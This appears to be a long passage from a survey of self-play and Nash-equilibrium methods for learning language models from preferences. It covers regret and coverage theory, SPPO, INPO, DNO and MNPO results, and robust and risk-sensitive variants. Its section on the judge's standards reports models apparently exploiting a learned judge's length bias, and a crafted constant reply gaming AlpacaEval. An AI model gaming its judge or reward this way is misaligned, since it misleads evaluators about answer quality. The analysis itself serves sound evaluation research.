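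The quadratic bound applies only to exploitability in the regularised game. In the example with τ = 0.1 and a true win rate of 52%, the reference policy has an exploitability of 0.01 in the original game, 20 times its loss in the regularised one. Making τ smaller narrows this difference but weakens the bound. To guarantee an exploitability of δ in the original game, τ must be roughly proportional to δ, and the bound 2ε²/τ then requires ε to be roughly proportional to δ too. The number of comparisons needed is therefore again of order 1/δ².

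### Regret and exploration in regularised games

The quadratic bound explains why some algorithms have logarithmic regret. After t comparisons, the estimation error is typically of order 1/√t. If the loss in each round is proportional to this error, the total over T rounds grows as √T. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the total grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is of order log T. All the regret rates below are for one-step regularised games and use best-response regret, which evaluates each policy against its own best opponent.

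Lee and colleagues describe each answer by d features and let the log-odds of a preference depend on the products of the two answers' features. This can represent cycles. In their greedy sampling algorithm, the learner fits the preferences, solves the fitted game and draws one answer from the solution. The other answer comes from a separate exploration policy that must cover every direction in the space of features. If C measures the coverage of the least-explored direction, the regret over T comparisons is at most of order

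d⁴(log T)²/(τC) or d²√T log T/√C, whichever is smaller.

The logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the other bound only after a very large number of comparisons, about 4 billion when d = 10, C = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, ignoring constants. The regret also excludes the exploration policy, which produces half of the answers.

For tasks with many features but a simple preference structure, Lee and colleagues propose exploring first and then committing to one policy. The regret grows as √T or T^(2/3), depending on the length of the exploration phase. It has no separate factor for the number of features, d, but d still affects it indirectly because C can be at most 1/d.

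*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) doesn't assume that an exploration policy with good coverage is available. Its main agent solves the game for the fitted preferences. A second policy, the enhancer, is chosen as the opponent against which the fitted preferences are most uncertain, given the data so far. The judge then compares a large batch of answer pairs, each containing one answer from each policy.

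This design needs few policy updates but many comparisons. If the eluder coefficient, which is related to the eluder dimension, is 10, 20 rounds are enough, and the number of rounds hardly depends on the target accuracy. With about 600,000 candidate preference functions, 95% confidence and a target accuracy of 0.05, the theorem requires 2.9 million comparisons per round, or 58 million in total.

Many practical methods have no separate exploration policy and rely on self-play to produce varied answers. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail badly for INPO, the method with a fixed reference policy that served as a baseline for COMAL. In the regularised equilibrium, the ratio of two answers' probabilities can be up to exp(1/τ) times their ratio under the reference policy. An answer can therefore matter at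 equilibrium even if the reference policy almost never produces it. If self-play never draws this answer, the learner can't find out how good it is.

In their worst-case example with τ = 0.01, INPO can draw almost 900 million samples and, with 95% probability, still have a duality gap above a fixed constant. The theorem doesn't imply that INPO usually fails. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, it clearly improved a language model with an even smaller τ of 0.0025 and only 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds.

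The alternative, ENPO, adds a loss term that keeps each round's new policy close to the previous one, and uses an explorer policy to generate answers in areas where the data leave the most room for disagreement about the policy. These changes remove the exponential dependence on 1/τ, and the regret grows roughly as √T. But T counts rounds, and round t uses about t³ comparisons, so a hundred rounds take about 26 million. If N is the total number of comparisons, the average error shrinks only as N^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many comparisons.

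BENPO, a second algorithm by Nan and colleagues, reduces the regret to log T by searching for informative answers to each prompt separately. The table compares the main results, omitting factors that depend on the complexity of the preferences.

| Method | Regret over T rounds | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' greedy sampling | (log T)²/τ or √T log T | Solutions to the fitted games and an exploration policy with good coverage |
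| Ye and colleagues' enhancer | √T | Solutions to the fitted games and a search for uncertain opponents |
| ENPO | √T, with a power of 1/τ | A search for an explorer policy and about t³ comparisons in round t |
| BENPO | (log T)/τ | Solutions to the fitted games and a search for uncertain answers |

Lee and colleagues' logarithmic bound has no factor exponential in 1/τ, although Nan and colleagues describe it as still exponential. The theorem avoids such a factor by assuming good coverage. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier analysis without this assumption had a factor of exp(9/τ), which is about 10³⁹ when τ = 0.1.

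### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed set of old comparisons can't explore. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner with fixed data can still match a good policy if the data cover it, meaning that they contain enough examples of what that policy does. The learner does this through pessimism, which means it treats poorly covered actions as bad and avoids them. It may therefore miss an even better policy.

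In a preference game, a policy that avoids an unfamiliar answer can still lose to an opponent that uses it. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, and two possible sets of preferences.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 50% | 50% |
| X against Z | 75% | 0% |
| Y against Z | 0% | 75% |
| An equilibrium policy | Always X | Always Y |

The dataset contains answers X and Y in equal numbers, and never Z. It covers an equilibrium policy in both cases, but the comparisons look the same in both, so the learner cannot determine which case it is in, however much of this data it has. If the learner always chooses X and the second case is true, Z beats it every time. Its best policy is to choose each answer a third of the time, which has an exploitability of 1/12 in both cases.

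*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves the general result for one-step games. It constructs two games and a dataset distribution in which every answer of some equilibrium policy appears at least half as often as that policy uses it. Every algorithm still has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of the two games, however large the dataset. This gap is for preferences scaled from −1 to 1 and equals an exploitability of 1/32 on the 0-to-1 scale. The bound holds even if the learner knows that the preferences are one of two candidates.

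Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had found the same problem in Markov games with many steps. In their example, each player has two actions, and the data include the payoffs for three of the four combinations. Depending on whether the missing payoff is 0 or 1, the equilibrium is in one corner of the payoff table or the opposite one. The data cover the equilibrium in both cases, but any algorithm has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of them. Swapping the players in this example doesn't swap their payoffs, so it isn't a preference game, and the 2024 result needed a new construction.

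Cui and Du prove that learning is possible when the data cover every pair of policies in which one player uses an equilibrium policy and the other uses any policy, and that no weaker coverage condition is enough. This condition, which they call unilateral concentration, is weaker than requiring every possible pair of actions, since the data can leave out pairs in which both players depart from equilibrium. Their bound on the duality gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

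Their result doesn't transfer directly to preferences over separately produced trajectories, because the players in their games see a shared state. For one-step preference games, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* measures coverage by

C = max of π(x)π\*(y) / (μ(x)μ(y)),

over all policies π and all answers x and y, where π\* is an equilibrium policy and μ is now the policy that generated the data. The numerator is the probability of a pair when one player is at equilibrium and the other is free to choose. The denominator is the probability of that pair in the data.

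If the data for the task with three endings come from the coin-tossing policy, the hardest pair to cover has C as the equilibrium player's ending and either B or C as the opponent's. The coefficient is

(1 × 4/7) / (1/4 × 1/4) = 64/7, or about 9.1.

If the policy that generated the data never chose "go", the coefficient would be infinite.

The algorithm in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* first fits a preference function to the existing comparisons, then runs self-play on the fitted preferences. Its penalty combines the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The duality gap shrinks in proportion to the coverage coefficient divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. A second error term depends on the number of unlabelled answers, which are usually cheaper to collect. A more precise version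 of the theorem requires the data to cover only an approximate best response to the learned policy, instead of every possible opponent.

### Coverage over many steps

Coverage becomes much harder for long tasks if each trajectory counts as one answer. In the earlier example, an old policy made 20 binary choices at random. If the equilibrium policy follows one particular sequence, each of its choices appears in half of the data, but the complete sequence appears in only about one episode in a million.

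A hidden reward can avoid this problem because the learner can combine good steps from different trajectories. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study fixed datasets in which each trajectory has a single label for its total reward. The learner looks for per-step rewards that explain these totals, and uses pessimism when it chooses a policy. They prove that it needs about

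H⁴C/ε² trajectories,

where C here is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the data do. In the example with 20 choices, this ratio is 2 if earlier choices don't affect later states. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on H or ε. With a reward label at every step, the number grows only as H³, so having a single label per trajectory costs one extra factor of H. The same dependence on H and on coverage holds for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, apart from factors that depend on the model.

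This works only because total reward is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even if the data cover each step well. In the example with 20 choices, about a million random episodes would contain only one success, and the learner could tell little from the failures about which choice was wrong. A judge who compares whole trajectories may have all-or-nothing preferences like these. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* leaves extending its results to general Markov decision processes for future work.

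Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can have enough coverage for language models. The bound they prove for the one-step regularised game also requires coverage of the equilibrium policy against all opponents. Its coefficient can be smaller than a ratio of probabilities, because comparing some answers can help the learner predict preferences between others. But they cite evidence that, during training, the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one can exceed e²⁵, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes, one of which could plausibly supply training data for the other.

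They therefore trained one language model on a fixed set of comparisons and another in three rounds, collecting new comparisons with the current policy in each round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the first model had a 9.4% win rate against GPT-4, and the second had a 17.7% win rate. The second model also trained on more comparisons, so better coverage may explain only part of the improvement.

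## Language models trained by self-play on preferences

Ye and colleagues trained their second model in three rounds, each on new comparisons of the model's own answers. Most self-play methods for language models follow the same schedule. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge (usually another model) compares them, and training makes the winning answers more likely. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Each prompt is a one-step preference game. The methods differ mainly in the loss they use to compute an update from a few comparisons.

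### A squared loss from multiplicative weights

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the multiplicative-weights update. Their method, SPPO, is separate from Swamy and colleagues' SPO. For a given prompt, the update from policy π_t is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A neural network has no table of answer probabilities to multiply, so the update has to become a target for training. Taking logarithms gives

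log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η × P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

The network provides the log-probabilities on the left. To estimate the win rate on the right, the model writes K answers, the judge compares every pair, and each answer's results are averaged. But Z is a sum over every possible answer, so SPPO replaces log Z with η/2 and minimises

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η × (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))²,

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. The loss raises the probability of an answer that wins more than half its comparisons and lowers that of an answer that wins less.

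The constant is accurate only for small steps. In the task with three endings, if the current policy reaches each ending a third of the time, the three target probabilities add up to 100.3% when η = 1. With η = 1,000, the value in Wu, Sun and colleagues' experiments, the target probability for A alone would be about 10⁴³. An exact update with that step size would move the policy almost entirely to "always A", the best response to the starting policy. In practice, the loss gives the direction in which the policy moves, and the short training run limits how far it goes. The convergence proof covers the average policy and needs a step size proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

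DPO and IPO cancel log Z exactly by subtracting the equations for two answers, but their losses then control only the gap between the answers' log-probabilities. If the winner's log-probability falls by 1 and the loser's by 2, the gap widens even though the winner has become less likely. SPPO avoids this by giving each answer its own target.

Wu, Sun and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. The model wrote five answers to each prompt and trained on the best and worst, as judged by PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Iterative versions of DPO and IPO also used PairRM and sampled new answers each round.

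The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own. The table shows length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's bias towards long answers. The starting model scored 17.1%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
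| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

The methods scored almost the same after one round, and SPPO's lead grew mostly because the other two stopped improving. But SPPO led by only about two points over a DPO model that the company Snorkel had trained from the same base model with the same judge, which scored 26.4%. Estimating win rates from two answers instead of five made little difference, giving a final score of 28.3%.

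### Learning from who won

Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons per prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates at all. Their method, INPO, targets the regularised game with the same update as EGPO's trial step, which blends the current policy with the reference policy μ and favours answers that win more often. For any two answers, let

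h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ητ log(μ(y)/μ(y′)) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′)).

The exact update makes h(y, y′) equal to η times the difference between the two answers' win rates. INPO instead minimises

(h(winner, loser) − η/2)²,

which requires only the result of one comparison. The target η/2 is usually wrong for an individual pair but works on average. In 100 comparisons, an answer with a 60% win rate appears about 60 times as the winner and 40 times as the loser, so the loss pushes it up more often than down.

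The proof expands the squares. Since h is a difference of the form g(y) − g(y′), each loss equals the average of h², plus a constant, minus 4η times the covariance between g(y) and the win rate of y. The same policy therefore minimises both. The losses are equivalent only if the two answers are drawn independently from the current policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers and trained on the best and worst, so the equivalence doesn't strictly hold in their experiments.

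The experiments started from a Llama-3-8B model with supervised training and ran for three rounds. Both INPO and the iterative DPO baseline collected new answers, which were judged by either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model that takes both answers together as input. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark in the table, contains 500 technical questions, and GPT-4 Turbo again judges the answers.

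| Method | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 30.6% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| INPO | Preference model | 41.5% | 38.3% |

INPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points even with the reward model, whose preferences can't form cycles. Its advantage there must come from something other than handling cycles, such as the loss, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or better tuning. Removing that penalty lowered INPO's AlpacaEval score with the preference model from 41.5% to 37.5% and made the answers slightly longer.

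### What direct Nash optimisation changes

Rosset and colleagues proposed direct Nash optimisation, or DNO, in 2024. In theory it also follows multiplicative weights, but it uses a cross-entropy loss to match the differences between answers' win rates. The practical version departs much further from the game:

1. The current model writes several answers, and a stronger teacher model adds one of its own.
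2. An annotator model scores each answer, and training keeps only pairs with a large difference in score.
3. The model trains on those pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference. Some pairs from earlier rounds are mixed in.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an iterative form of DPO. The annotator gives each answer a single score, so the preference pairs from one round of scoring can't form a cycle.

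Tsai and colleagues at the chip-design software company Synopsys re-implemented the practical version and tested it in 2024. They had found no public code or earlier independent re-implementation. With GPT-4o as the annotator and teacher, three rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Replacing GPT-4o with a larger open-weight model from the trained model's own family kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral.

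Varying the number of sampled answers from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points, although more samples should give a better estimate of how each answer compares with the current policy. Removing the teacher's answers, leaving out earlier pairs, and keeping only pairs in which the teacher won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Several past policies at once

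*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to many players. Each player's payoff is its average result against the others, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The update starts from a geometric mean of the opponents' policies and raises the probability of answers with a high average win rate against them.

With pairwise comparisons, playing against several opponents is equivalent to playing against one that picks among them at random, so the extra players don't change the symmetric equilibrium. But they can change how training approaches it. Including older versions of a policy as opponents should make the policy less likely to lose the ability to beat them.

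In the version for language models, the current policy generates both answers in a pair. A weighted combination of past policies' log-probabilities keeps the new policy close to several predecessors instead of one. DPO, SPPO and INPO are special cases with different combinations, targets and measures of error. Another version trains several policies, each with its own reward model, but the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

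Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds. A reward model supplied the preferences, and GPT-5-mini judged the benchmarks.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO, one reward model | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| MNPO, several reward models | 56.0–59.6% | 50.3–51.2% |

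AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each score can have a standard error of up to about 1.8 points from sampling alone, and MNPO's 1.2-point lead over INPO could be chance. Its lead on Arena-Hard is larger. INPO's lead over DPO is much smaller here than in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' experiment. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, MNPO scored 3.3% and the baselines scored zero, a difference of one problem.

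### Whether the gains depend on the game

Comparing a self-play method with DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of new samples, which help on their own. SPPO and INPO beat versions of DPO that also sampled new answers each round, so fresh data can't fully explain their gains. The size of the advantage varies a lot, and Tiapkin and colleagues' Nash Prox only narrowly beat online DPO. Tuning explains part of this variation. When Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO and online DPO and tuned only the learning rate, both ended up worse than the starting model, and they drew no conclusions about either method.

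There is less evidence that solving for an equilibrium causes the gains. INPO's advantage persisted with a judge that couldn't produce cycles, and MNPO's main version used only such a judge. Even PairRM, SPPO's judge, rarely produces them. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found cycles in 1.4% of triples of real model answers.

A method can also use win rates as a reward without seeking an equilibrium. ArenaRL, for example, gets a useful training signal from tournament rankings without solving a game. SPPO and INPO seek an equilibrium, but their guarantees cover the average policy, while their experiments evaluate individual models after at most three rounds. COMAL runs 18 iterations with a moving reference policy, which comes closer to the procedure in its proof.

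### The judge's standards

A policy that is unbeaten under a learned judge can still be beaten under people's preferences. Suppose that people prefer a short answer to a long one 55% of the time, while the judge prefers the long one 55% of the time. Always giving the long answer is then an equilibrium policy for the judge, but it has an exploitability of 0.05 under people's preferences. Finding the judge's equilibrium more accurately would not reduce this exploitability.

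In SPPO's experiments, the final IPO model probably exploited the judge, PairRM. PairRM preferred it to the final SPPO model, although it scored eight points lower on AlpacaEval. Its answers were also about 600 characters longer, and Wu, Sun and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit PairRM's bias towards long answers.

Language models used as judges can also favour an answer because of its position or because it resembles their own writing. Averaging judgments over both orders removes a simple position bias but not a length bias, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. Length-controlled scores reduce length bias during testing, but the policy may already have learned to write longer answers.

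Using the same judge for training and testing hides these errors. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the training answers and judged the final test. Tsai and colleagues cite research showing that a judge favours models trained on its own output. The average bias score is about 24% when the judge and the data generator are the same model, and between 3% and 9% when they are different models from the same family.

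Tsai and colleagues also cite an extreme case in which a program that gave the same specially crafted reply to every prompt reached 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With such a judge, the best response to a good language model might be a trick like this rather than a model that gives better answers.

Changing the judge can change scores considerably. Mixtral-8x22B scored 30.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' results, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 9.6% in Wu, Huang and colleagues' results, which used GPT-5-mini. Scores in this section's tables are therefore comparable only within each table.

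### Exploitability beyond benchmarks

The benchmark results above come from fixed opponents rather than opponents trained to beat the finished model, so they give only a lower bound on exploitability. Without the length adjustment, SPPO's final Mistral model won 31.0% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Its exploitability under that judge is therefore at least 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19, if an opponent may use GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

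When PairRM re-ranked 16 answers from SPPO's final model and the top one was kept, the length-controlled score rose from 28.5% to 32.1%. Wu, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that training hadn't over-optimised the model against PairRM. It also suggests that the model was some way from equilibrium even by PairRM's standards. At an exact equilibrium, every answer the policy gives wins half its comparisons, so PairRM would have had no basis for ranking one above another.

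Researchers have trained opponents against frozen policies in other games, as in the attacks on KataGo. In tests of Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate small network as the opponent for each position at the table.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) applies a simpler test to current language models playing matching pennies, a game that requires randomisation. For each prompt, the opponent's action is chosen using half of a model's replies and scored against the other half. Across six models, the opponent gained between 16% and 56% of its equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomiser, the estimated gain fell to 14% or less. A preference-trained model could be tested the same way, by choosing for each prompt the candidate answer that does best against half of the model's answers, then comparing it with the other half.

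### Planning for an uncertain judge

Ahmed and colleagues address errors in the judge with a robust game, which replaces the single estimated preference function with a set of plausible ones around it. The learner maximises its win rate against the worst-case combination of opponent policy and preference function from the set.

In the task with three endings, suppose that C's true win rate against A could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, instead of exactly 60%, and that the other two probabilities are known. The table compares the original equilibrium policy with the policy that minimises worst-case exploitability.

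| | Original equilibrium | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Probability of B | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| Probability of C | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Exploitability if C beats A 60% of the time | 0 | 0.033 |
| Worst-case exploitability | 0.057 | 0.033 |

The robust policy uses B less because A might beat B without losing much to C. This protects it better in the worst case, but it is no longer guaranteed to be unbeaten if the estimate is exactly right.

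Finding the worst case is hard in general because the opponent's best policy depends on the preferences and vice versa. Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the learner, its opponent, an adversary that alters the preferences, and a variable that penalises the adversary for altering them too much. They prove that the average policy approaches the best robust value, up to an approximation error, at a rate of 1/√T. This guarantee covers prompts with a finite list of answers, but the sampled version used for language models has no guarantee.

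In 60 small games whose cycles included one very narrow margin, robust training always improved the worst-case result when the size of the uncertainty set matched the test. But policies trained for large errors did worse on average than the standard method when the actual errors were small.

For a more realistic test, Ahmed and colleagues used the robust method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the judge. Three language models not used in training then compared its summaries with those of a model trained with Nash-MD, which is better evidence than a comparison by PairRM itself. The robust method won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of six settings and statistically tied in the sixth, at 49.2%. But it also replaced Nash-MD's blended opponent with a separately trained one, so the adversary may not account for the whole improvement.

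### Accounting for bad matchups

A good average win rate can also hide bad results against some answers. Suppose answer X wins 50% of the time against each of the opponent's answers, while answer Y wins 90% of the time against half of them and 10% of the time against the rest. Both have an average win rate of 50%. But if we count only the quarter of the opponent's answers that each does worst against, X wins 50% of the time and Y wins only 10%.

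The risk-sensitive games in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to these bad matchups. For example, conditional value at risk averages only the worst share of outcomes, and entropic risk counts every outcome but gives more weight to worse ones.

Self-play still works with these risk measures, even though the players' adjusted payoffs no longer add up to a constant. One player's win probability is 1 minus the other's, and adding a constant to every outcome shifts the risk measure by that constant. The players' valuations of answers therefore differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect which answers they prefer, so a single learner can again play both sides. The final policy converges when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is strong enough to offset the distortion from the risk measure.

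The experiments tested models against eight opponents on prompts from a safety dataset. An answer won only if a language-model judge preferred it and a harm model rated it safer. The table shows average win rates on each model's worst 12.5% of prompts, for an ordinary IPO baseline and four risk-sensitive versions of it.

| Prompts | Ordinary IPO | Best risk-sensitive version | Other three versions |
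|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% | 37.1% | 30.8–36.8% |
| Safety conflicts with helpfulness | 33.8% | 40.3% | 34.2–37.2% |
| Most severe safety problems | 57.2% | 60.9% | 54.8–56.8% |
| Mild safety problems | 50.8% | 53.6% | 48.6–49.4% |

The version with strong entropic risk improved on the baseline in every group. The other three did better on the first two groups but slightly worse on the two groups with safety problems. Each figure is based on only about 12 of 100 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. The baseline compared each answer with only one opposing answer, while a risk measure needs several, so some of the improvement may come from the extra comparisons.
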